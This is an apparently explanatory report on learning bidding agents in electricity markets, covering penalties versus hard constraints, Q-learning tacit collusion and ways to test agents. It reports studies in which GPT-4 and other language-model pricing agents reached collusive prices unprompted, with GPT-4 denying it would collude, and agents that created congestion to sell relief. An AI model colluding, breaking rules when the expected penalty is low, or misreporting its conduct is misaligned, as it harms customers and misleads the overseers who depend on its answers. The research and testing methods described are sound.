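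One response is to include the legal risk in the objective. Suppose a breach earns €50,000, the fine is €1 million and the chance of detection is 2 per cent. The expected fine is 0.02 × €1,000,000 = €20,000, so the breach is worth €30,000 on average, and software that maximises expected profit will commit it. To deter the breach, the fine would have to exceed €50,000 / 0.02 = €2.5 million.

The problem remains when breaches are repeated. If each breach has an independent 2 per cent chance of being detected, it takes 35 breaches before at least one is more likely than not to have been detected, and by then the gains total €1.75 million.

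JPMorgan paid US$410 million in total, including the US$125 million it returned. If that US$125 million was its whole gain, the same calculation shows that a decision-maker concerned purely with money would have been deterred only if the chance of being caught seemed higher than about 30 per cent.

Learning software may not even take the €20,000 into account. Unless somebody builds a regulator into the training simulator, the software learns that breaches go unpunished. Real penalties often arrive years later, as Byrd points out, far too late to affect the score for a five-minute interval. Designers could put a much larger fine in the objective, but the software would still break the law whenever the gain exceeded the fine.

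### A penalty or a hard constraint

A penalty lowers the software's score for unwanted behaviour. If the score is reduced by €10,000 for a suspicious bid, the software will avoid that bid on a quiet afternoon but may submit it when a price spike makes it worth €50,000. A hard constraint makes the bid impossible, whatever the market price.

Byrd tested both approaches. One agent could not cancel orders or place bids below the market price, so it could not spoof. Another had all six actions, but its reward for a profitable trade shrank as the detector's score rose. At a score of 0.9, a US$1,000 profit counted as US$100. A third agent received its full reward but became less likely to choose actions that the detector scored as suspicious.

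| Agent | Average daily profit (US$) | Average detector score | Fast traders' average result (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| Hard constraint | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| Penalty on profit | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |
| Suspicious actions less likely | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the last two agents remained profitable without learning to spoof. That conclusion is open to doubt because the fast traders lost almost 50 times as much as they did under the hard constraint. The same detector both guided and evaluated these agents, so they may have learned profitable behaviour that it couldn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method only inhibits behaviour the detector can recognise.

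A different weakness of hard constraints is that someone has to define the forbidden behaviour precisely. That is easy for a maximum bid price but much harder for a misleading rebid, because each step may be acceptable on its own. A broad rule can also block useful behaviour. A ban on all rebids would prevent some deception but also stop a battery owner from correcting a bid based on an outdated forecast.

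It is probably best to use hard constraints wherever a clear line exists, and penalties for patterns that are only suspicious. Whoever tests the software should then use a detector that was not used to train it.

### What the provider is paid for

The software provider may have different incentives from the owner. Suppose the provider receives 10 per cent of the battery's revenue. A breach that brings in €50,000 earns the provider €5,000, but the €1 million fine falls on the owner, who is responsible for the bids. Unless the contract makes the provider share the fine, the provider profits from the breach even if it is certain to be detected.

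A fee based on revenue can also encourage the provider to overuse the battery. If a cycle earns €30 per MWh after charging costs but causes €35 of wear, the owner loses money while the provider still collects its fee. Basing the fee on profit after wear fixes this, but does not solve the problem of the fine. A flat fee removes the provider's direct gain from a breach but weakens the reward for good forecasting.

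Incentives are more complicated when one provider bids for several owners. Suppose it manages five batteries in the same region, each with 40 MWh to sell at $100/MWh. If one battery stays out of the market, the price rises to $130/MWh. That battery can sell its energy later for only $20/MWh, so its owner gives up 40 × (100 − 20) = $3,200. The other four owners together gain 160 × 30 = $4,800.

No owner acting alone would leave their battery idle, but software that maximises the clients' combined revenue would idle one of them, and the provider's fee would rise by $160. An owner can ask for a contract that requires the provider to optimise each battery separately, and should check that the provider also trains and tunes the software that way. This example involves only one decision-maker, whereas separately trained bidders would have to learn to coordinate.

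### The case for profit-seeking batteries

Profit is still a useful objective for a battery, because buying when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive generally moves energy to the times when people need it most. The question is how far market power reduces this benefit.

Anunrojwong and colleagues modelled a single large battery that could sell either a day ahead or in real time. They compared running it to minimise the system's costs with running it for its owner's profit. The profit-seeking battery discharged less in total, shifted some sales from the day-ahead market to real time, and responded less to unexpected demand. Even so, it delivered 75 to 89 per cent of the saving that the cost-minimising battery achieved.

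On Eschenbaum and Greber's simulated platform, a household without its own battery or solar panels saved about 40 per cent on its annual bill. Strategic bidding by battery owners reduced that saving by about 8 per cent, to roughly 37 per cent of the bill.

These results are a good reason not to treat every high battery bid as harmful. Anunrojwong and colleagues also found that many rules meant to curb market power raised total costs, so a badly chosen limit can do more damage than the withholding it prevents. But their model assumes that all other generators bid at cost. They cite earlier work by Sioshansi in which storage could make society worse off when generators also bid strategically. Neither model includes misleading rebids or compensation payments like those JPMorgan exploited.

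Both studies found that competition between battery owners greatly reduces the harm. In Eschenbaum and Greber's simulations, most of the distortion disappeared once the storage was split among more than three owners. That benefit depends on the owners bidding independently, and it could disappear if they all used one provider whose software maximised their combined revenue.

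## How separately trained bidders learn to keep prices high

A provider that maximises its clients' combined revenue can hold back supply because one calculation controls every battery. Separately trained programs each maximise only their own profit and can communicate only through their prices, but in simulations they still often reach high prices. Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that is slow but easy to inspect. Researchers have reproduced the high prices many times, but they still dispute whether the programs hold prices up by punishing one another or fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

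### How a Q-learning agent updates its estimates

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise and a column for each bid it can make. Each cell holds a Q-value, which estimates the total future profit from making that bid in that situation and choosing the best bids afterwards. After every round, the agent updates one cell:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

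Here *s* is the situation, or state, in which the agent made the bid *a*, π is the profit it earned, and *s′* is the state that followed. The "max" term is the highest value in the row for *s′*, where *a′* stands for any bid available there. As before, δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves toward the figure in square brackets. If α is 0.5, it moves halfway.

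The agent usually makes the bid with the highest Q-value. With a small probability, ε, it picks a bid at random instead. This is called exploration, and designers normally reduce it as training goes on.

### Eleven evenings of learning

The two battery owners described earlier each bid high or low every evening. Each earns $50,000 if both bid high and $30,000 if both bid low. If only one bids low, that owner earns $60,000 and the other earns $20,000.

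Suppose the rival always bids high if the two bids matched the previous evening and low if they differed. Game theorists call this rule "win-stay, lose-shift". The most successful Q-learning agents in the simple market of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) learned it by themselves.

The agent remembers only whether the last two bids matched, so its table has four cells. Let δ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every cell start at $500,000, which is the value of earning $50,000 every evening forever. The agent experiments on the first two evenings and then always picks the bid with the highest value. Amounts are in thousands of dollars:

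| Evening | Previous bids | Agent's bid | Rival's bid | Agent's profit | New value of the agent's bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matched | Low | High | 60 | 505.0 |
| 2 | Differed | High | Low | 20 | 485.0 |
| 3 | Differed | Low | Low | 30 | 492.3 |
| 4 | Matched | Low | High | 60 | 504.0 |
| 5 | Differed | Low | Low | 30 | 487.9 |
| 6 | Matched | Low | High | 60 | 501.6 |
| 7 | Differed | Low | Low | 30 | 484.7 |
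| 8 | Matched | Low | High | 60 | 499.0 |
| 9 | Differed | High | Low | 20 | 470.8 |
| 10 | Differed | Low | Low | 30 | 482.3 |
| 11 | Matched | High | High | 50 | 500.0 |

On the first evening, the value of undercutting rises to 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × (60 + 0.9 × 500) = 505, so undercutting looks better than bidding high. But after each undercut, the rival bids low the next evening and the agent earns at most $30,000. These low earnings reduce the values in the "differed" row, and later updates then reduce the value of undercutting. By the eighth evening, that value is below 500. On the ninth, the agent bids high after a mismatch, because a high bid is now valued slightly above a low one (485.0 against 484.7), but it earns only $20,000. On the tenth, it bids low and the bids match again. On the eleventh, it bids high, and it keeps doing so unless it experiments again.

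In this punish-and-forgive pattern, the rival bids low for one evening if the agent also bids low, and then both return to high bids. The agent has learned to avoid undercutting even though its table doesn't describe the rival or the rival's rule.

### What memory, patience and exploration contribute

Without memory, the agent's table would have only one row, and a rival without memory could not respond to an undercut. Bidding low would earn $10,000 more whatever the other owner did.

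Undercutting gains the agent $10,000 on one evening and loses it $20,000 on the next, so it pays only if δ, the weight the agent gives to the next evening's profit, is below 0.5. If δ is zero, the agent considers only the first evening and undercuts, because it earns $60,000 by undercutting and $50,000 by keeping its price high.

An agent has to explore, because it cannot learn what follows a low bid without trying one. But one agent's random exploratory bids also make the other's results harder to interpret.

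Learning is easier in the example than in a real market because the rival's rule never changes. When both agents learn at once, each one's evidence goes out of date as the other changes its behaviour. No general theorem guarantees that Q-learning agents will reach stable strategies in these conditions, so researchers run simulations to see whether they do.

### The experiment by Calvano and colleagues

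Most later work starts from an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, which simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices simultaneously. Unlike a seller in Case A, a firm that raises its price loses only some of its customers. Each unit costs 1 to produce. If each firm cared only about the current round, both would charge about 1.47, whereas a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

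Each agent chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the first figure to just above the second, and remembered both prices from the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95. Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each. They ended a session once neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds.

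They measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − one-round equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − one-round equilibrium profit)

Δ is 0 when the firms earn what they would in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist. It was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the combinations, and 0.85 in the one studied most closely. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. When one firm's cost was a quarter of the other's, Δ was still 0.71. Letting a firm enter and leave at random reduced it to less than 0.60.

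Agents without memory earned little more than they would have gained from rounding prices up to the nearest available price. Reducing δ to 0.35 lowered Δ to 0.16, of which rounding could explain up to 0.12. These results suggest that memory and patience matter much as the theory of tacit collusion predicts.

Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to undercut its rival for a single round. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. Undercutting reduced the agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small undercut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further cut makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were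 simply drifting back to their resting point.

### Collusion by mistake

High profits can also come from poor learning. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) gives evidence that agents may reach seemingly collusive prices because they explore too little, and that they compete harder when they explore more thoroughly.

The battery owners' game shows how this can happen. Suppose both agents have a δ of zero and no memory, so each agent's table holds only two numbers. Early in training, both bid low and learn that a low bid earns $30,000. Both then happen to try high bids at the same time and learn that a high bid earns $50,000, so both keep bidding high. If one agent then tries a low bid, it earns $60,000, but with α at 0.5 its value for a low bid rises only to $45,000, so it returns to bidding high. A second try would raise that value to $52,500, above the value of a high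 bid. If exploration stops before then, both agents keep bidding high, although neither would punish an undercut.

*Less than meets the eye* (2024) attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishment to this combination of simultaneous experiments and slow updating. It reports that seeming collusion can arise quickly even among short-sighted agents with no memory. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the argument to simulated battery operators that saw only past prices and their own payoffs. The operators quickly learned seemingly collusive behaviour, which may also have come from imperfect exploration.

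Calvano and colleagues' agents without memory earned low profits, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete. But outcomes depend on how agents explore and how fast they update, so both groups of researchers may be right about the agents they studied. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports this view with a mathematical analysis of Q-learning that gives conditions under which high prices persist without punishment, and others under which the agents learn to punish an undercut forever.

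### Would undercutting have paid?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested the punishment explanation directly in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same simulated market, then switched off learning and examined the finished tables. The pairs reproduced the original pattern. After a forced undercut, the rival cut its price in 99 per cent of pairs, and prices returned to their old path in 98 per cent. Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

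Several other results are hard to reconcile with punishment. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced an agent to *raise* its price, the rival still cut its own in 94 per cent of pairs. In 89 per cent of pairs, the agents eventually returned to the same outcome whatever the previous prices were, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Agents also did badly against a rival scripted to keep its price high until it was undercut, then compete forever. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of them had undercut it.

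Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each agent's trained partner and found that it would have raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues had found that their agents gave up only about 0.2 per cent on average, and that both agents were already playing best replies in about half of the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the tests used. In their reading, Calvano and colleagues checked whether an agent could profit from a single change at the prices a pair normally reached, whereas their own test allowed the agent to keep deviating. When they trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent.

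The new results weaken the claim that these agents enforce high prices. The learned responses make a brief undercut unprofitable, which may be enough to deter an agent that tests one round at a time. They would not deter a rival that could plan further ahead.

Longer training does not reliably remove the high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured them with an index that is 0 at the one-round equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.67 after 2 million rounds and was 0.64 in a single run of 10 million. When the algorithms could choose from 200 prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, the index fell to 0.23. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices, but they measured profits instead of prices and continued training until behaviour was stable.

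Customers pay the high price whatever its cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Waiting longer to publish bids could weaken an arrangement that depends on detecting and punishing undercutting. It would do less to change the behavior of agents that have never properly tested a lower price.

### Pricing agents built on language models

A language model can set prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for each of two firms in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They instructed the model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. In each round, the model received up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself.

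Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the priority, and the other stated that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the one-round equilibrium within 300 rounds. The instructions that stressed profit brought profits close to the monopoly level, while the others led to a profit gain of about 0.55 on Calvano and colleagues' measure.

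The models' notes occasionally included warnings against price wars. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The researchers also erased the model's other notes each time. This may have contributed to the changes, but it cannot easily explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

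The effects of small changes to instructions can be hard to predict. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits, which should weaken collusion, left prices almost unchanged and led to more talk of price wars. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no, so a supervisor should not rely on the model's answer. They repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions, and profits were still about 43 per cent of the way from the one-round equilibrium level to the monopoly level. They also found similar behaviour among buyers in auctions where the winner pays its own bid.

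Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied what happens when the sellers differ. They used openly available DeepSeek models and ran each combination ten times:

| Sellers | Price above the one-round equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Only one can see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Language model against a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
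| Language model against a Q-learning agent with a fixed table | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

For comparison, the monopoly price is about 31 per cent above the equilibrium. Differences in patience, information and type of algorithm all reduced prices, but a difference in model size hardly did. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices.

Keppo and colleagues also report that five identical agents raised prices by only 3 per cent, but they compared every price with the equilibrium for two sellers, about $1.47. If the demand settings stayed the same, the equilibrium price for five sellers is about $1.31, and the price they report is about 15 per cent above that. Having more sellers still limited collusion, but less than the 3 per cent figure suggests.

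Other studies model problems closer to those electricity sellers face. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market among themselves. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2025), Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi examined the collusive strategies of reinforcement-learning agents with a limited stock to sell, a constraint that batteries share.

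### A proof for repeated quantity competition

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove that high prices do not always come from poor learning, so better learning may not lower them. They study Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price.

Each firm in their model has a belief about how its rivals will respond to recent events, and plays close to the best reply to that belief. The firms keep their strategies fixed for a block of rounds. Afterwards, each firm may test its belief against what it observed. If the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm may still explore by drawing a new one, with probability

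ξ<sup>f(V)</sup>

where V is the discounted profit the firm expects, f is an increasing function and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. If ξ is 0.01, a firm with f(V) = 1 explores 1 per cent of the time, and a more profitable firm with f(V) = 2 explores 0.01 per cent of the time.

The firm with the lowest profit is therefore the most likely to disturb an arrangement, so arrangements last longest when that firm's profit is high. Wang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, the firms spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest expected profit among them.

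In the Cournot market, the proof then constructs a punish-and-forgive equilibrium. The firms restrict their output, return to one-round equilibrium quantities for a fixed number of rounds if they detect a deviation, and then restrict output again. The long-run outcome must give the worst-off firm at least roughly what it would earn under this arrangement. So in every long-run outcome, the lowest profit in the market is higher than in the one-round equilibrium. If the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount, which is often the monopoly level.

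The result requires patient firms with long enough memories and accurate public information about each firm's output. There must also be some set of outputs at which every firm earns more than in the one-round equilibrium. The theorem shows that under these conditions some learning settings lead to collusion, but it does not cover every setting a designer might choose, although Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable".

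Electricity sellers meet some of the conditions. They deal with one another many times a day, software can store a long history, and the NEM publishes bids the next day. Other conditions are much less realistic. Demand and costs stay fixed in the model, and every firm knows how output affects its profits. Rivals also have to change strategies at the same times and repeatedly restart the game with an empty history, which competitors in a live market cannot do. Long memories also take a lot of computing, because if two firms each have ten possible outputs, three rounds of accurate records produce a million possible histories.

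The theorem also does not estimate how long the process takes, so it cannot show how likely commercial bidders are to collude. Several of these conditions could be easier to meet in a simulator, because the developer would control the clock, the market and all the agents.

### Training time and matched algorithms

The simplest objection is that the learning takes too long. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. At one round every five minutes, that would take about eight years, during which the market would change many times. This is a good reason to doubt that basic Q-learning agents would learn to collude from scratch in the NEM.

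However, developers don't have to train agents in a live market. In the simulated market, a session takes only a few seconds of computer time. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) used strategies that algorithms had already developed by playing against one another. It also cites a finding that 27 per cent of companies offering repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning.

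An agent trained this way may later face a rival it did not train with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. As the agents kept learning, prices recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. But at five minutes per round, even 40,000 rounds would take about 139 days. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with learning switched off, and their price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

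That protection depends on the agents not having trained against each other. Two owners who use the same provider may be running copies that have, and a few companies serve much of the NEM's battery fleet. Anyone approving a learning bidder should ask which rivals it trained against and test it with agents from other training runs as well as with copies of itself.

Language models largely remove the problem of training time. The patient pairs in Keppo and colleagues' experiment settled after an average of 195 rounds, which would take about 16 hours at five-minute intervals. Settling would probably take longer in real markets, which are less stable than the simulation, but the eight-year figure does not apply to bidders that use language models.

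Bidding algorithms can keep prices high without matching exactly. Language models struggled to coordinate with Q-learning agents, but models of different sizes coordinated almost as well as identical ones. Fish and colleagues found prices above the one-round equilibrium even when the two firms used different instructions. The firm whose instructions mentioned the benefits of lower prices charged less and earned more. A mixture of software can therefore reduce the risk of coordination, but two products with different names may rely on the same underlying model, so different names are weak evidence of a useful mixture.

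## Testing bidding agents in a simulated electricity market

Most of the pricing experiments described so far had no power lines and no pivotal suppliers. In an electricity market, a learning program can reach a high price just by discovering that customers can't do without its plant, so a test has to separate market power from coordination. In August 2026, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou published a detailed test of this kind. Anyone approving a learning bidder could follow the same steps:

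1. Build a simulated market with power lines, demand and bidding rules.
2. Calculate the prices and profits that would result if everyone bid at marginal cost.
3. Train the agents until their behaviour settles.
4. Force one agent to pursue its own immediate profit, and watch how the others respond.
5. Train the agents again with very little memory or concern for the future.
6. Starting from the trained bids, let the agents take turns switching to their most profitable bid.

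### The market and its competitive benchmark

The simulated market has seven connection points, called buses, joined by power lines. Four generators with a total capacity of 157 MW serve a demand of 66, 85 or 96 MW. Their marginal costs are either all €20 per MWh, spread between €10 and €30, or spread between €1 and €40. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran every combination of demand and costs with and without limits on the power lines, for a total of 18 settings.

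Without line limits, no generator is pivotal. Without the largest generator, which has 42 MW, the other three can supply 115 MW, so the residual supplier index is at least 1.2 even at the highest demand. With line limits, a generator may be pivotal for the buses around it. Comparing the market with and without line limits therefore isolates the effect of the network.

Each agent chooses a single number, the slope β of its bid curve. The curve starts at the generator's true marginal cost and rises with output:

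bid = marginal cost + β × (share of capacity in use)

If the marginal cost is €20 and β is 100, the bid at half capacity is €70. The agent can set β anywhere from 0 to 4,000, and the market caps prices at €4,000. After each round, the agent receives data on its own output, its profit and the price at every bus, but not its rivals' bids.

For the benchmark, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou cleared the same market with every generator bidding at marginal cost. They then calculated the markup:

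markup = (observed price − benchmark price) / benchmark price

In both Case A and Case B, the price is €50 and the benchmark is €20, so the markup is 150 per cent. The same formula works for profits, but the benchmark profit in both cases is zero, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou put a small minimum in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

### Training the agents and choosing the cases

The agents trained for 100,000 market rounds in each setting, equal to almost a year of five-minute intervals. They bid at random for the first 4,000 rounds and explored less and less until round 90,000. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou took their measurements from the last 10,000 rounds.

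Each agent chose its bids with a neural network called an actor. During training, other networks called critics estimated how much profit a bid would bring. The critics could use joint information about the market that real competitors would not normally share. After training, each actor bid using only its own history. Researchers call this approach centralised training with decentralised execution.

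Markups were generally modest without line limits. With line limits, they were much higher, and they increased with demand and with the similarity of the generators' costs.

To find settings worth investigating, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also calculated how much each agent could gain in one round by changing only its own bid:

deviation gain = (best possible profit − current profit) / current profit

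The gain is the extra profit an agent could earn by changing its own bids while its rivals' bids stay fixed. It is nearly 100 per cent in Case A and zero in Case B. A positive gain may arise because the agent's strategy accounts for retaliation or because the agent has learned badly.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for settings where behaviour was stable enough to test, the agents were not all bidding at the upper limit, and at least one agent could gain a worthwhile amount by deviating. They chose three settings, all with limits on how much power the lines could carry.

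### Three behavioural tests

In the first test, an optimiser took over one trained agent's bidding. In every round, it chose the bid that would earn the most if the rivals repeated their latest bids. To find that bid, it calculated how the market operator would dispatch the plants and set prices for each possible bid. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for a punish-and-forgive pattern.

With low demand and large cost differences, the rivals' bids clearly followed this pattern. With low demand and medium cost differences, two rivals responded strongly while the third barely changed its bids. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that the third was free-riding, because the other two could punish the deviator without its help. With medium demand, the rivals did not clearly punish the deviator, and it kept its gain.

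The second test repeated the training with a very low discount factor and a much shorter memory. If coordination had been keeping bids high, the bids should have fallen.

In the third test, the agents started from their trained bids and took turns choosing the most profitable reply to the others' latest bids. Economists use this procedure, called iterative best response, to search for a Nash equilibrium. If profits rise at first and later fall below their original level, each agent has a reason to undercut the others, but the competition that follows leaves them all worse off.

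| Setting (with line limits) | Response to a deviator | With little memory or patience | Taking turns to best-respond | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Punished, then forgave | Punishment stopped, but bids did not consistently fall | Profits rose, then generally fell below the trained level | Consistent with tacit collusion |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals punished | Punishment stopped, but bids did not consistently fall | Profits rose, then fell below the trained level for all | Consistent with tacit collusion |
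| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear punishment | Bids hardly changed | No such pattern | Market power created by the network |

### Why bids stayed high without memory

Punishing an undercutter takes memory and patience. The second test removed most of both, and the punishments disappeared.

A pivotal generator can profit from a high bid without either. Demand, costs and line limits also stayed the same within each setting, so even an agent with little or no memory could learn one profitable bid and keep repeating it.

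In the two low-demand settings, agents with almost no memory stopped punishing undercuts, which Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count as evidence of collusion. This is weak evidence, because such agents could hardly have responded to an undercut, whether or not punishment had been keeping prices high. Their bids did not consistently fall, which is more informative because it suggests that market power explains much of the markup even in these settings. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou accept that it explains part of the markup.

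### What the cases and the shared training imply

The two positive results out of three don't show how often the agents collude, because Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose the settings that looked most suspicious and did not run the behavioural tests on the other 15. The chosen settings were also more likely to test positive in the third test, because the selection and the test both checked for profitable deviations.

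The network comes from a case study in *The emerging threat of artificial intelligence on competition in liberalized electricity markets* (Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan, 2022). It favours collusion because its design allows strongly collusive equilibria. This makes it suitable for testing whether tacit collusion can emerge, but poorly suited to estimating how often it would.

Centralised training further limits where the conclusion applies, because rival companies would not normally let their software learn from pooled information. But a provider that trains bidders for several clients in one simulator could easily pool their information, so the results are most relevant to owners who share a provider.

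### Stricter ways to identify collusion

Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan instead called an outcome collusive if every participant earned more than it would in any Nash equilibrium. The €50 price in Case A meets this criterion, because both sellers earn nothing in the one-round equilibrium.

In Case B, the sellers could never meet the criterion. Each earns €1,800 in the equilibrium where it is the low bidder, and they can't both earn more than that because their joint profit is at most €3,000. The criterion therefore would not detect two sellers who coordinated by taking turns as the high bidder. It avoids mistaking ordinary market power for collusion, but as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou point out, using it requires finding all the equilibria first, which is practical only in a simplified market.

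Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, measured exploitability instead. They froze the trained policies of all agents except one, retrained that agent, and recorded how much more it could earn. They repeated this for every agent. The group's exploitability is the largest of these gains.

Exploitability sounds like the deviation gain, but it keeps rivals' policies fixed instead of their bids. A frozen policy can still respond to an undercut if it takes past prices into account. If the rival in Case A punishes an undercut by bidding at cost for two hours, the deviation gain is high, but a retrained agent would find nothing to exploit. Measured over many rounds, the two numbers together can therefore separate explanations that either one alone would confuse:

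| Explanation for a high price | Deviation gain (rivals' bids fixed) | Exploitability (rivals' policies fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination backed by punishment | High | Low |
| Unilateral market power | Low | Low |
| Poor learning | High | High |

The Q-learning agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined fit the last row best, because a better plan could exploit their trained partners. The table doesn't reveal every kind of coordination, since sellers who take turns in Case B would score low on both measures and look like sellers with ordinary market power.

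### Falling prices on a 39-bus network

Xu and colleagues trained bidding agents for ten generators on a standard 39-bus test network with line limits, start-up costs and a price cap of $150 per MWh. Each agent submitted ten-step bids for 96 intervals a day. The average price fell during roughly the first 200 training episodes and then settled at $46–47 per MWh.

The fall in price during training is weak evidence that the agents learned to compete, because prices at the start reflect bids that the agents have barely begun to improve. Xu and colleagues also didn't compare the final price with a marginal-cost benchmark, so the markup is unknown.

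Their exploitability results are more useful. Retraining raised an agent's profit by at most 1.27 per cent and by about 0.20 per cent on average, and six of the ten agents gained nothing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the agents were close to a Nash equilibrium.

All six agents earned less after retraining, and Xu and colleagues recorded these losses as zero. One agent's profit fell by 2.7 per cent. A true best response can't earn less than the existing policy, so in that case the search fell at least 2.7 per cent short of the best response, which is more than the largest gain it found anywhere. Low exploitability found this way makes large mistakes unlikely, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones.

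### Independent learners in larger markets

*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested bidding agents mainly on a simplified British grid with 29 buses and 66 generators. It used a year of British demand data, with 36 days kept back for evaluation. Each agent chose how far above marginal cost to bid. The agents had no centralised critic and could not communicate.

In the day-ahead market, the agents settled on bids of about 1.5 times marginal cost. On two other networks, including a 151-unit model of the NEM, they bid 1.07 to 1.29 times cost.

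A generator that raised its bids alone gained nothing, but total profit would have been higher if all 66 had bid twice their marginal cost. The agents had stopped raising bids at about the point where none could gain by going higher alone, which suggests market power without coordination. A supervisor repeating the check should also test lower bids, because when sellers coordinate, each can gain by undercutting the others.

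The same algorithms behaved differently under other market rules, so a result from one market is a poor guide to how the same software will behave in another. In a real-time market, where a generator that raised its bid often lost sales to rivals, bids fell during training to between 1.04 and 1.40 times cost. In a market for reserve capacity, no generator acting alone could gain more than £80,000 a day by raising its reserve bid. Together, all 66 could have gained £9.05 million a day by bidding £150 per MWh, but the trained agents earned only £0.56 million to £3.69 million more than they would have by bidding at cost.

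Pan and colleagues simulated a local market in which the network operator pays battery managers to relieve overloaded lines. In their most worrying result, the bidding agents planned more charging, which put more load on a congested line and created extra demand for the relief they sold. The agents kept their offers close to the minimum price, so a test that measured only prices would have missed this conduct. In one version with 24 battery managers, the share of periods in which the operator had to buy relief rose from 5.0 to 18.7 per cent. The effect largely disappeared when Pan and colleagues excluded the extra charging from the baseline used to calculate how much relief was needed.

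### Earlier simulations

Concern about bidding agents that learn predates the current software. *Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets* (2007) reported tacit collusion among Q-learning generators on a two-node network, both with two agents and with eight.

*Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) studied how large a seller has to be before it can raise prices. The simulation modelled the United Kingdom in 2018, with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. One company, or a group acting as one, learned to bid while all the others bid at cost. Average prices rose by about 25 per cent once the learner controlled more than about 11 per cent of capacity. Above about 35 per cent of capacity, prices jumped to £170–220 per MWh. With a price cap of £150 per MWh, prices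 mostly stayed between £60 and £80 whatever the learner's size.

These thresholds are not safe limits for a real market. The model has no line limits, so it leaves out the local market power that was so important in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's results. Kell and colleagues rewarded the learner according to the average market price instead of its own profit. They also had each group of companies act as a single learner, so coordination within the group was built in, and the simulation could not test whether separate companies would learn to coordinate.

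### How a simulation can mislead

If demand in the simulation never changes, agents can recognise undercutting more easily than in a real market, so the test may exaggerate the risk of coordination. Agents can also memorise a single profitable bid. A better test varies demand and outages and evaluates the agents on days not used in training.

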